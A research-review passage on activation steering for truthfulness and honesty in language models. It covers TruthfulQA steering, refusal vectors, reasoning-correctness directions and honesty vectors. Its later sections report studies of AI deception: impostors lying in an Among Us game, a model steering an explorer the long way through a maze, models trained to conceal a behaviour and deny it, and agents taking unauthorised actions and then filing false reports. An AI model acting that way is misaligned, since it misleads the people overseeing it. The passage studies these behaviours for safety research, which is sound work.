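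| Model | Steering | True | Informative | True × informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 50.6 | 96.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 |
| | Inference-time intervention | 50.2 | 94.7 | 47.5 | 54.0 |
| | Optimal control | 73.2 | 92.7 | 67.8 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 47.4 | 97.4 | 46.2 | 64.7 |
| | Inference-time intervention | 59.1 | 90.1 | 53.2 | 67.2 |
| | Optimal control | 65.8 | 96.7 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
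| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 55.2 | 96.4 | 53.2 | 78.8 |
| | Inference-time intervention | 59.1 | 96.5 | 57.0 | 79.0 |
| | Optimal control | 80.8 | 94.4 | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 57.0 | 97.0 | 55.3 | 82.8 |
| | Inference-time intervention | 55.9 | 95.2 | 53.2 | 83.0 |
| | Optimal control | 86.8 | 97.6 | 84.7 | 75.4 |

Inference-time intervention raises the share of true answers by about 12 percentage points in Llama and by 4 in the 14B Qwen model, but slightly lowers it in the other two models. Optimal control raises it by 18 to 30 points in all four.

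These gains may be slightly overstated. Skifstad and colleagues tuned every method to do well on the main measures, and they didn't compare against a random vector. Their comparison also seems to contain a copying error, since two of the other methods have identical results to the second decimal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These problems seem unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points.

### Facts, hedges and denials

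A truth score might rise because the model recalls more correct facts, avoids making definite claims, or writes in a style that the judge tends to rate as true.

The truth rate alone would reward a model for hedging. "I have no comment" contains no false claim and so counts as true, which is why the informativeness rate is needed as well. The product of the two rates is still not the share of answers that are both true and informative, unless the two properties are independent. If $T$ and $I$ are the rates and $B$ is the share of answers with both properties, we only know that

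$$T + I - 1 \;\le\; B \;\le\; \min(T, I).$$

In the optimal-control results for the 14B Qwen model, $B$ is at most 55.2% without steering and at least 80.8 + 94.4 − 100 = 75.2% with it, a gain of at least 20 points. The same calculation gives at least 15 points for Gemma and Llama and at least 27 for the 32B Qwen model. So if the judges are right, the steered models give many more answers that are both true and informative, and hedging can't explain that increase.

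The calculation is much less conclusive for inference-time intervention in Llama. The truth rate rose by 12 points while informativeness fell by 7, and the gain in $B$ could be between 2 and 14 points. Much of the improvement may come from answers that avoid the question.

However, a model can give an informative true answer without stating a fact it would otherwise have missed. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions, and the right answer is often to deny one. For example, a model can correctly answer that nothing in particular happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Denials on any topic use similar words, such as "no", "nothing" and "there is no evidence that". One vector can make these words more likely after any question, as it can with "TRUE" or with the "I don't know" that Sadeghi and Becker produced on PopQA, but it can't do the same for the name of a particular director or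 country.

If this is how the gains arise, steering should help less on questions that ask for a name or a date. Ying and colleagues' tiny average effect on SimpleQA fits this prediction, but they used directions trained on statements and scored answers, so their experiment differs in more than the type of question. A more informative test would split the TruthfulQA results by whether the right answer is a denial or a specific fact.

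The MMLU results are also evidence against a general improvement in factual knowledge, because a vector that helped a model find correct answers in general shouldn't lower its exam score. With optimal control, the score drops by about 7 points in both Qwen models, which have the largest gains on TruthfulQA. It drops by 3 points in Gemma and hardly changes in Llama.

The control method doesn't always harm exam performance. When Skifstad and colleagues used it to reduce toxic language, the MMLU scores of the same two Qwen models changed by less than a point. Scores may have dropped in the truthfulness runs because those runs needed stronger steering. The vector may also make the model less likely to choose familiar-sounding answers, which would help on TruthfulQA, where such answers are usually wrong, and hurt on an exam, where they are more often right. This explanation is speculative, and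 the drop could have other causes, such as trouble with the multiple-choice format.

The judges may be sensitive to style too. They are 7-billion-parameter models trained on this benchmark, and they may have learned that answers in a debunking tone tend to be true. A steering method tuned on their ratings could then score well by producing that tone. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking people to rate a sample of answers without telling them which came from a steered model.

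### How much depends on the benchmark

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a simpler steering experiment with random controls. They trained a linear probe on correct and incorrect answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, then steered along the probe's direction while the models wrote answers to the other 617. They added the vector at every token in one layer, in doses from −5 to 5, where one unit was 5% of the average activation length.

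Without steering, 56% of Qwen2-7B's answers were wrong. At the strongest dose, steering away from correctness raised the error rate to 61% and steering toward it lowered the rate to 52%, a difference of 9.1 points before rounding. The table gives this difference in percentage points for all six models. The orthogonal control is a random vector with its component along the learned direction removed.

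| Model | Errors without steering | Learned direction | Random | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 56% | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 72% | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65% | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57% | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

In five of the six models, the learned direction has a clearly larger effect than either control. In Gemma, both controls change the error rate by more than the learned direction does, so its result is hard to distinguish from noise. Cho and colleagues get 7.3 points for Gemma by subtracting the orthogonal control's effect of −4.5 from the learned effect, but the sign of a random vector is arbitrary. The opposite vector would probably have had an effect of about 4.5, and the subtraction would then have given −1.7.

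The 9.1 points also include the harm from steering away from correctness. Compared with no steering, the strongest dose toward correctness in Qwen2-7B lowers the error rate by only about 4 points, or about 25 of the 617 questions. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. A question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, and the steady trend across doses is better evidence than this one comparison.

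The way Cho and colleagues judged the answers is a more serious problem. They counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the benchmark's list of true answers than with its list of false ones. Under this rule, "It is a myth that people use only ten percent of their brains" could easily count as an error, because it repeats nearly all the words of the false claim. An answer such as "I'm not sure" also counts as an error if it shares no words with either list. A vector that only changed how the model phrases its answers could therefore change the error rate.

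In a separate test on 300 written answers, Cho and colleagues found that the word-overlap rule agreed poorly with Qwen2-7B's verdicts, so they did not report how well their probe detects errors in free text. The same caution should apply to the steering result, which relies on the word-overlap rule alone.

Their probing results suggest that the direction may be specific to TruthfulQA. In eight models, probes trained on TruthfulQA answers had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, where 0.5 is chance. On a fourth, HaluEval, they did worse than chance in all six models with reported scores, although a probe trained on HaluEval was nearly perfect. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions had a cosine similarity of 0.08. Training on several datasets raised the average AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether the direction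 also steers answers on another dataset, so their experiment only shows that a TruthfulQA direction affects TruthfulQA answers.

In another measurement relevant to True/False labels, they showed Qwen2-7B an answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of "Yes". On three ordinary datasets, this probability separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95. On TruthfulQA its AUROC was 0.48, about chance, while a classifier that read the activations reached 0.93. A direction that changes the model's yes-or-no judgment may therefore be quite different from one that separates right from wrong TruthfulQA answers, and a gain from one is little evidence of a gain from the other.

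The probes may partly detect style. Cho and colleagues found that GPT-2 features for hedging and abstract language correlated with incorrect answers, and features for names and numbers with correct ones. The correlations were weak, at most 0.24. Adding phrases such as "Simply put" to the answers hardly affected the probe for Qwen2-7B. This rules out some superficial cues, but the probe could still be detecting whether an answer is vague or specific.

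Directions learned from supplied answers also seem to fit the model's own answers less well. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 on answers the researchers supplied but 0.688 on answers Qwen2-7B generated. Since the generated answers were single letters, unreliable judging can't explain the drop.

### Changing only the first word

In all of these experiments, steering acts throughout the answer, so it is hard to tell whether it changes the content or only the opening, from which the rest follows. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) offers a way to separate the two. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, 488 of them about events after the model's training data ends. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused 147. The refusals nearly always began with the words "As of my knowledge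 cutoff".

Kazei trained a probe on the last activation before the answer to predict whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. This gives a vector for refusal rather than truth. Kazei then added this vector at the last token of the prompt and let the model write without further intervention. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each type, with the dose as a multiple of the average activation length.

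| Original answer | Outcome | −1.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens with a refusal word | 0% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Judged a refusal | 10% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Judged a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Judged wrong | 77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct | Judged correct | 93% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |
| Correct | Judged wrong | 7% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 33% |

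At the two highest doses, 97% to 100% of the originally wrong answers open like a refusal, but only 30% are refusals. Measuring only the first token would therefore have made steering look almost completely successful. For example, when asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the unsteered model named Luis Llosa, while the steered model began with "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez. Both names are wrong, as the director is Jacques Audiard.

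As a control, Kazei left the activations unchanged and forced the model to begin its answer with a given word. The model refused 37% of the same questions when forced to begin with "As" and 27% when forced to begin with "No". Two other vectors, one from a sparse autoencoder and one optimised to produce refusal words, also gave refusal rates of about 30%, even though the three vectors are 50 to 81 degrees apart. Kazei infers from the similar rates that the whole effect passes through the first token.

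But the experimental design guarantees this. In Qwen, Kazei added the vector after the last of the model's 28 layers, so the changed activation only goes through the final normalization and the output matrix, and attention can't carry it to later tokens. In the earlier notation, the indirect part of the effect is zero, so steering can change only the first token. The model also always picked the most probable next token, so two runs with the same first token continue in the same way. The three vectors would therefore have to give the same answer whenever they produced the same first token, whatever they represent.

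The experiment shows how much an answer can depend on one word. Steering away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, and the new openings turned about a third of the correct answers into wrong ones. So a steered model may give fewer correct answers even though its access to the facts is undamaged, and it may refuse or deny more often without any change in its internal assessment of those facts.

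The groups are too small to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 37%. With 30 questions, a rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 49%. The judge was Qwen3-1.7B itself, although a second grader agreed with it on 85% of a sample of 60 steered answers. Random vectors of the same length had a smaller but noticeable effect at doses of up to 0.9. With these vectors, up to 40% of the wrong answers opened with a refusal word, and up to 13% became refusals.

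Kazei also steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 19, where later layers can still respond to the vector. Doses of 0.3 and 0.9 times the activation length turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random vectors. A dose of about six times the activation length turned 87% into refusals. The gap between opening and content therefore varies with the model and the dose. Llama-3.2-3B refused so often without steering that only 12 wrong answers were left to test, too few for a clear result.

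### A correctness direction without a clear effect

Kazei ran a similar experiment in Qwen3-1.7B with a direction for correctness instead of refusal. The probe for this direction used the layer 18 activation at the end of the question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Kazei again steered once, at the last token of the prompt, on 30 questions the model had answered correctly and 30 it had answered wrongly.

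At the strongest dose, adding the vector and subtracting it each made 17% of the wrong answers correct, whereas a vector for correctness should have opposite effects in the two directions. Of the originally correct answers, 80% to 83% stayed correct in both cases. Across six doses, 10 of the 30 wrong answers became correct at least once, but five questions accounted for most of the changes, and one answer became correct at every dose, positive or negative. On these questions, the model had only narrowly missed the right answer or had hedged about a fact it had learned, so any disturbance could have made its answer correct, as with the nearly tied answers in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

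This is evidence against the idea that any direction that predicts correctness can be used to produce correct answers. It is weak evidence about truth directions in general, mainly because Qwen's correctness direction may contain little information about correctness. The probe was right in 82.4% of cases, but a classifier given only the question's text, topic and expected difficulty was right in 80.0%. The vector may mostly separate easy questions from hard ones, in which case there is no reason to expect that adding it would help the model recall a fact. In many cases the model also had no fact to recall, since 246 of the 402 wrong answers in the whole set were about events after its training data ends.

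Llama-3.2-3B would be a better model for this test. Its correctness probe beat the best text-based classifier by 24.9 percentage points on PopQA questions, compared with 4.4 for Qwen, and carried over well to other datasets. But Kazei reports steering along a correctness direction only in Qwen. The large doses are also a problem, because they can push activations at a middle layer well outside their normal range, where a failure to improve answers isn't surprising.

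Kazei acknowledges that the result is in tension with the gains that Li and colleagues reported, and notes three differences. TruthfulQA consists largely of misconceptions, inference-time intervention steers several attention heads, and its directions come from comparing truthful with untruthful answers rather than successful with failed recall. Kazei also steered only once, before the answer, while inference-time intervention keeps steering as the model writes.

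The most important difference may be in what is compared to find each direction. A TruthfulQA direction comes from comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, so the topic cancels out, while Kazei's comes from comparing different questions before the model has written anything. Both are called correctness directions, but there is no particular reason for them to coincide.

The type of question could also explain much of the conflict. On a question about a misconception, the model may have learned both the popular answer and the right one, and modest steering can determine which one it gives. If the model never learned who won a prize, steering has no correct answer to bring out. The forced openings are weak evidence for this explanation, because starting with "No" corrected 2 of the 30 wrong answers without any steering. Forcing the same word might help far more on TruthfulQA,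 where a denial is so often right. If it raised the truth score about as much as steering does, most of the reported gain would not require a truth direction.

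## Multi-step reasoning and agentic tasks

Kazei's forced openings show how strongly one word can shape a short answer. In a long chain of reasoning, a model can also correct a bad start or build many further steps on it. Each step the model writes becomes input for the next, so steering affects later steps through the text as well as through the activations.

A simple model shows how much depends on whether the language model corrects its mistakes. Suppose that at each step, reasoning that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and reasoning that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability $r$. If steering repairs one step and then stops, it raises the chance that the reasoning is on track $n$ steps later by

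$$(1 - e - r)^n.$$

With $e = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$, that is only 8 percentage points after five steps. If the model never corrects itself ($r = 0$), it is 59 points.

When steering acts at every step, small effects accumulate. In a model that never corrects itself, lowering the per-step error rate $e$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the chance of ten correct steps in a row from 35% to 60%, and raising $e$ to 0.15 lowers it to 20%. A vector with a small effect on each step could therefore change the conclusion a lot. A clear change to an early step might still leave the conclusion unchanged.

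### True equations and dead ends

Reasoning can also go wrong without containing a false statement. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) study a task in which this happens routinely. They call it ChainSearch and base it on the numbers game from the television show *Countdown*.

The player gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of the numbers and replaces them with the result, which must be a positive whole number. The player doesn't have to use every number. In ChainSearch, the model lists the remaining numbers after each move. When it gives up on a branch, it writes BACK and returns to an earlier state. At the end, it writes one expression that should equal the target.

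Suppose a model must combine the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 to reach 425, and it starts with 6 × 75 = 450 and 10 ÷ 10 = 1. It now has 1, 3, 50 and 450, and can still reach the target with 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 1) = 425. If it instead plays 1 × 450 = 450, it is left with 3, 50 and 450, which cannot make 425. This move is a mistake even though its equation is true, so there is no reason to expect a direction that separates true statements from false ones to separate it from a good move.

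Nwadike and colleagues therefore use two other labels. Reachability is whether the model can still get from the current state to the target without going back. It can change several times within a trace, since a bad move makes the target unreachable and BACK can make it reachable again. Final-answer correctness is whether the finished expression equals the target, and it is the same at every position in a trace.

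The paper's example of an unreachable state is wrong. The paper claims that after 6 × 75 = 450 the model can't reach 425 without backtracking, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. The error is harmless if it is only in the illustration, but similar errors in the labels would make the reachability results less reliable. The final-answer results would not change in either case.

### Finding a direction for correct reasoning

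Nwadike and colleagues trained a transformer with 3 million parameters and four layers from scratch. It first learned the format from about 6.9 million traces of random legal moves, then trained on about 808,000 traces that a search algorithm produced. The finished model solves 71% of new problems, which leaves enough failures to compare with the successes. Because the model is small, the researchers could test many positions, layers and attention heads, and generate a fresh trace for every intervention.

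They built their directions in three ways:

1. They trained a linear probe to separate correct from incorrect cases and used its weights.
2. They took the difference of means between the same two groups.
3. They searched directly for a vector that makes a correct final expression more probable.

For the direct search, they kept the model fixed and minimised

$$\sum_i -\frac{1}{|a_i|}\sum_{t} \log p(a_{i,t} \mid a_{i,<t},\, h_i + v)$$

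over the vector $v$, where $a_i$ is a correct expression for problem $i$ and $h_i$ is the activation they add $v$ to. The model reads its own original trace up to the answer while the search runs.

The probes predict the final answer better than chance from early in the trace, and their AUROC rises to about 0.94 by the end. The late figure is less impressive because by then the trace itself usually shows whether the search has reached the target. The early predictions are closer to real forecasts, but they could partly reflect how hard the problem is, as Kazei's correctness probe did in Qwen. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only the six numbers and the target would help test this.

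Reachability and final-answer correctness also have different directions, so there is no single direction for "correct reasoning". Even in the attention heads, where the two labels agree best, their difference-of-means directions have a cosine similarity of around 0.5. For a single label, though, the directions in the attention heads stay fairly similar from one position to the next, which made the heads the most promising place to steer.

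### Steering the search

Nwadike and colleagues tested the directions by having the model solve each problem with and without steering, then counting the answers that steering corrected and the ones it made wrong. When they steered attention heads, the best settings corrected 5 of 256 answers, but they also made 4 right answers wrong with the difference of means and 3 with the optimised vector. Probe vectors in all 22 heads corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. Steering affected the reachability of the next state just as rarely, sometimes improving it and sometimes worsening it.

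The optimised vector produced a net gain of 2 answers, or 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −1.4 to 2.9). The experiment could have missed a small benefit, but not one as large as the 18 to 30 point increase in the share of true answers that Skifstad and colleagues achieved on TruthfulQA. The apparent harm from the probe vectors could also be due to chance. If steering were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 7 would occur about a third of the time.

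Other checks count against a useful correctness direction. Reversing the sign of the difference of means did not consistently reverse its effect, and steering randomly chosen heads worked about as well as steering the heads that best separated the two classes. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors changed how long the traces were, how often the model backtracked and whether it wrote a valid expression at the end, but these changes did not improve its reasoning.

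In their sweep over steering strengths, Nwadike and colleagues tried each setting on only 16 problems, which is a weak basis for choosing one. When steering changes perhaps one answer in thirty, the strength that does best on 16 problems may do so by luck.

The failure of the optimised vector is the most informative result, because this vector was selected for its effect on the answer, not for how well it classifies. But the search for it used traces that the model had already written. In the test, the model writes a new trace under steering, so its context soon contains numbers that it would not have written without steering. The correct expression also differs from problem to problem, so a fixed vector has the same difficulty here as it does with the names of countries and film directors.

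This result is weak evidence about large models. A four-layer network trained on only one game may have no mechanism that uses a signal for "this is going well", whereas a model that often checks its own work might have one. The directions also come from reasoning traces, not labelled statements, so the experiment doesn't test whether a True/False direction transfers to reasoning. Such a direction could do even worse, because Poulis and colleagues' truth probes transferred poorly to arithmetic with more operations.

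### Why changing a reasoning habit is different

Steering can change how a model reasons. Nwadike and colleagues cite work by Venhoff and colleagues, who used vectors to control how often reasoning models backtrack or express uncertainty. They also cite two studies in which final answers became more accurate when researchers steered behaviors such as reflecting on a step or switching approaches.

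A fixed vector is well suited to steering these habits because a model that is about to reconsider a step tends to use the same few phrases, such as "wait" or "let me check", whatever the problem is.

Better answers don't show that such a vector represents truth, as the simple model from the beginning of this section makes clear. Suppose a language model checks its work after 20% of its steps and finds an existing mistake in 60% of these checks. Then $r = 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. If $e = 0.1$, the reasoning is on track $r/(e+r) = 55\%$ of the time in the long run. If steering doubles the number of checks, $r$ rises to 0.24 and the share to 71%. The model is no better at recognising a mistake than before. It simply looks more often. (This assumes that extra checks never make it abandon a correct step. When they do, steering toward fewer checks could be what improves the answers.)

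A vector that changed the model's assessment of its steps should make it backtrack more from bad states than from good ones. Steering that only promotes the habit of backtracking would increase it from both kinds of state.

### When the effect reverses during a conversation

In a conversation, the model's input includes its own earlier replies, which can change a vector's effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-27B with a direction they computed from yes/no questions. They trained a classifier on the activations just before the answer to predict whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No", using both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

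With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question. After the conversation about chakras, adding the same direction made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about that topic. The conversation about consciousness did not cause this reversal. A vector that works as intended in one long conversation may therefore do the opposite in another.

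Conversations can also change answers greatly without steering. The model answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly at the start and none after the conversation. But the direction in this experiment predicts the same word that serves as the outcome, so the reversal is only evidence about labels. It doesn't show how a truth direction would affect several turns of free text.

### From verdicts to actions

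An agent is a model that acts through tools over many turns, for example by editing files or sending messages. If steering makes the agent label a false statement "TRUE" but doesn't change its actions or its later report, it has changed nothing that matters in the task.

Researchers can often measure such outcomes without asking for a verdict. In one setting from *The Point of No Return* (2026), a model guides an explorer through a maze and has a reason to send them the long way round. The environment records which path the model recommends. The paper derives its steering direction from the model's own reasoning about the task rather than from labelled statements. It finds the sentence where the model commits to deceiving the explorer, computes the average difference between honest and deceptive versions of that sentence, and adds this difference to selected attention heads while the model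 continues writing.

A limited search found no study that derives a direction from labelled true and false statements and applies it to an agentic task. Researchers who steer agents use directions for honesty or deception instead.

### A direction from honest and dishonest self-reports

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest tests of this kind in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole during a code review. The system prompt ends with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. An affected user then asks about the mistake, and the model writes a reply under each instruction.

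Herbster and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and trained a logistic regression to separate honest replies from dishonest ones. The resulting vector is close to the difference of means. It may contain a truth direction, even though it doesn't come from labelled statements. In the earlier notation, where $t$ stands for the truth of a statement and $d$ for the instruction, an honest reply is true and follows the honest instruction, while a dishonest reply is false and follows the dishonest one. The difference is $2t + 2d$, so truth no longer cancels, as it did when the model read the same statement under both instructions. The results don't show which term is responsible for the vector's effect. The share of $t$ may be small, because many dishonest replies probably deflect without stating anything false.

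Deflection also matters for measuring honesty. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) examines a lie-detection dataset in which 125 of Llama's 139 lies are false claims not to know the answer. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge separates lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. On a test like this, a steering vector could greatly improve a model's honesty score just by making the model less likely to write "I don't know".

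### Uniform and selective steering

Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of applying their vector. Let $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$ be the position of a token's activation along the honesty direction, and let $m$ be the logistic regression boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two methods are selective and leave a token alone if $\rho \ge m$. Below the boundary, one of them moves the token to a fixed target $s$ inside the honest range:

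$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v}.$$

The other moves it across the boundary by an amount that depends on how far below it was:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the token moves to its mirror image. The table shows what each method does to three tokens in an invented example, with the boundary at 0, the target at 6 and a uniform push of 8.

| Position before steering | Uniform | Target | Mirror ($\alpha = 1$) |
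|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| −0.2 | 7.8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| −5 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The selective methods differ most in the second row. The mirror method hardly moves a token just below the boundary, while the target method moves it to the same point as a clearly dishonest one. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues used the mirror method with $\alpha = 4$. This moves a token one unit below the boundary to seven units above it, much farther than a reflection would, although tokens near the boundary still move little.

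They tested the vector on 112 new scenarios and had another language model score honesty from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B scored about 93 under the honest instruction and about 23 under the dishonest one. Steering under the dishonest instruction raised the score to between 62 and 77, closing 56% to 77% of the gap between the two instructions. All three steering methods also kept the model honest in 20 five-turn conversations, in which a simulated user asked about a different part of the failure each turn. Uniform steering led to the most repetition and the mirror method to the least.

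On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie about facts they have learned, the target method raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. These are large changes in free text, but in all of these tests the model has already learned the facts, so steering only has to stop it from hiding them.

Two of the methods made Llama's replies to everyday instructions much worse. A judge comparing steered and unsteered replies preferred the steered one only about 9% of the time with uniform steering or the target method, and about 42% of the time with the mirror method, where 50% would mean no loss. In Llama, ordinary text lies close to the honesty boundary or below it, so the target method treats much of it as dishonest and moves it a long way. The target method did not have this problem in Qwen3.6-27B.

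The judge's coherence scores in the honesty tests stayed between 87 and 89 out of 100 with all three methods. These scores measure fluency and grammar, so they are weak evidence of whether a reply is useful. A steering experiment that reports only honesty and coherence could miss most of the damage.

### Steering players in a game of deception

The test closest to an agentic task is a text version of the game *Among Us* that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) developed to study deception. Five crewmates try to complete tasks and vote out two impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being caught. The prompt contains only the rules, with no instruction to lie, but the impostors lie because it helps them win.

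Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried to make Llama-3.3-70B impostors more honest with features from a sparse autoencoder. They found the features by comparing activations on TruthfulQA questions when the model pretended to be honest and when it pretended to be dishonest. One feature, for promoting honesty, distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But steering with the best features didn't work, because the impostors played as before at low strength and began to hallucinate at high strength. A feature that separates impostors from crewmates may reflect a player's role more than whether a given sentence is a lie.

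The published labels for such features may also be unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), which tests deception in a similar game, reports that features labeled for deception and lying in Gemma models did not activate on obvious examples of strategic lying.

Herbster and colleagues had much more success with the same game and Llama model. They steered only the two impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. An honesty direction from short self-reports can therefore affect the outcome of a long interaction between several agents.

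Honesty may not explain the whole effect. Impostors also lose if they play badly, and the target method severely damages Llama's replies to ordinary instructions, so some of the rise to 95% could come from incompetent play. The mirror method's 80% is better evidence for honesty, because that method harms general ability much less. Steering the crewmates in the same way would test this. If steering mainly makes players worse, the crewmates should lose more often, but honesty alone should barely affect their results, since they rarely need to lie.

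Herbster and colleagues also used their vector to investigate models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour and deny having it. An investigator agent that could steer such a model toward honesty with the vector discovered the behaviour in roughly 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% with an earlier honesty-steering tool. The agent uses steering but isn't steered itself, and the outcome depends on how the steered model answers its questions. A random vector of the same size would be a useful control, since any strong disturbance might disrupt trained concealment.

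### False reports by agents

*The Agent Knew* (2026) studies unauthorised actions by agents and the false reports that follow. It steers with several directions and measures how often the agent's report contains a lie.

The directions that detected lies best did not reduce them. Steering along the direction that forecasts lies, or along a difference of means, either failed to lower the rate of lies or ruined the reports. At the highest steering strength, the rate rose by 11 percentage points. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on scored answers, the difference of means was usually a good steering vector even though it was a weaker probe, but its advantage in steering evidently doesn't hold for every task.

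A separate honesty direction did reduce the share of false reports in a model called Muse, from 71% to 44%. Thirty reports changed from lies to non-lies, and 9 changed the other way. Some steered runs produced no report, but counting missing reports as non-lies gives a similar drop, from 62% to 36%. When the honesty vector was compared with a random vector, the rates were 45% and 67% respectively, so a general disturbance doesn't explain the effect. The paper calls the method "self-counterfactual" steering, which suggests that the direction comes from contrasting versions of the agent's own behaviour rather than from labelled statements.

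The honesty direction also reduced lies when steering acted only on the agent's reasoning and not on its report. So the vector doesn't have to promote honest-sounding words directly in the report. It can change the reasoning, which then changes what the agent reports.

In these tests, the agent wrote a new report about actions it had already taken. When *The Agent Knew* applied the direction to episodes that Muse then continued, the improvement did not carry over. A report covers a fixed record, but an agent that keeps acting creates new situations, and the same vector may have a different effect in each.

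## How to test one direction across answer formats

A limited search found no experiment that derives one direction from labelled statements and tests it, unchanged, on True/False labels, written answers and a task. The existing studies use different models, vectors, steering strengths and questions, so a large effect on labels in one study and a small effect on written answers in another can't be attributed to the answer format alone. An experiment that varies only the format would be fairly simple to run.

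Research on other kinds of steering gives good reason to expect results to differ between formats. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat to accept changes from its operators. With options (A) and (B) in the prompt, the model authorized a change to its tone. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, also found mismatches between formats when they tested published vectors on two Llama 2 models. A refusal vector greatly raised the score of the matching multiple-choice option but produced no more refusals in written replies. A sycophancy vector lowered its multiple-choice score but made the written replies more sycophantic.

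### One fact in four formats

The experiment would use each of several hundred facts, such as the fact that Lima is in Peru, in all four of these formats.

| Format | What the model gets | What the experiment measures |
|---|---|---|
| True/False label | "The city of Lima is in Chile. This statement is:" | Probability of TRUE against FALSE |
| Scored answer | "Which country is Lima in?", with "Peru" and "Chile" as fixed candidates | Log probability of "Peru" minus that of "Chile" |
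| Generated short answer | The same question | What the model writes |
| Later step | A parcel for Lima and a price list with postage of $12 to Peru and $19 to Chile | The postage that the model enters |

The scored answer and the generated answer can each change without the other. In one example, Pres and colleagues steered a model to be short-sighted and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. It still wrote that it would wait, but at the deciding word the probability of "immediate" had risen to 0.39, level with "latter", from at most 0.004 without steering. The written answer alone would not have shown this shift. Measuring only the score can also mislead. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested steering on new factual claims in three models. In Qwen3-14B the margin between the answers moved as intended, but the vector did not reliably improve the share of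 correct choices in any of the three models.

In the parcel task, the model doesn't have to give a verdict or name a country, so steering can only change the postage by changing how the model uses the fact. Models can also misread price lists, so the experiment needs a control prompt that states the correct country. If steering causes errors on that prompt too, something other than the fact is causing them.

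A variant of the task adds a sender's note, such as "Lima is in Chile", so that the prompt contains a complete statement and the vector can act as it does in the label test. If adding the vector makes the model treat the note as true, the model should enter $19. Half of the notes should be true, because the vector might only make the model more or less inclined to contradict people. Luo and colleagues found signs of this when they paired each fact with a user who was wrong about it and one who was right. In three of four comparisons, steering raised the score for correct answers to the mistaken user and lowered it for the user who was right.

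The variant also shows that the predicted effect depends on what the vector does. A vector that makes the model treat whatever it reads as true would lead to more errors with false notes, and might make the model less likely to correct its own wrong answers. A vector that makes the model answer from what it learned in training would have the opposite effects. Before running the variant, researchers should write down whether they expect adding or subtracting the vector to help in each format.

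### Fixing the direction, layer and dose

The direction should come from bare statements, with no question, answer options or verdict in the prompt. Gao and colleagues found that vectors taken from the last position before the answer, after the model had read the options, kept favouring the original option letters when the letters changed meaning. This effect was 98% smaller with vectors from the end of the scenario, before the options. The vectors from the end of the scenario therefore contained less about the letters, but this doesn't show that they captured the meaning any better.

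Before steering with a vector, it is also worth checking whether the differences between individual positive and negative examples point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works more reliably when they do.

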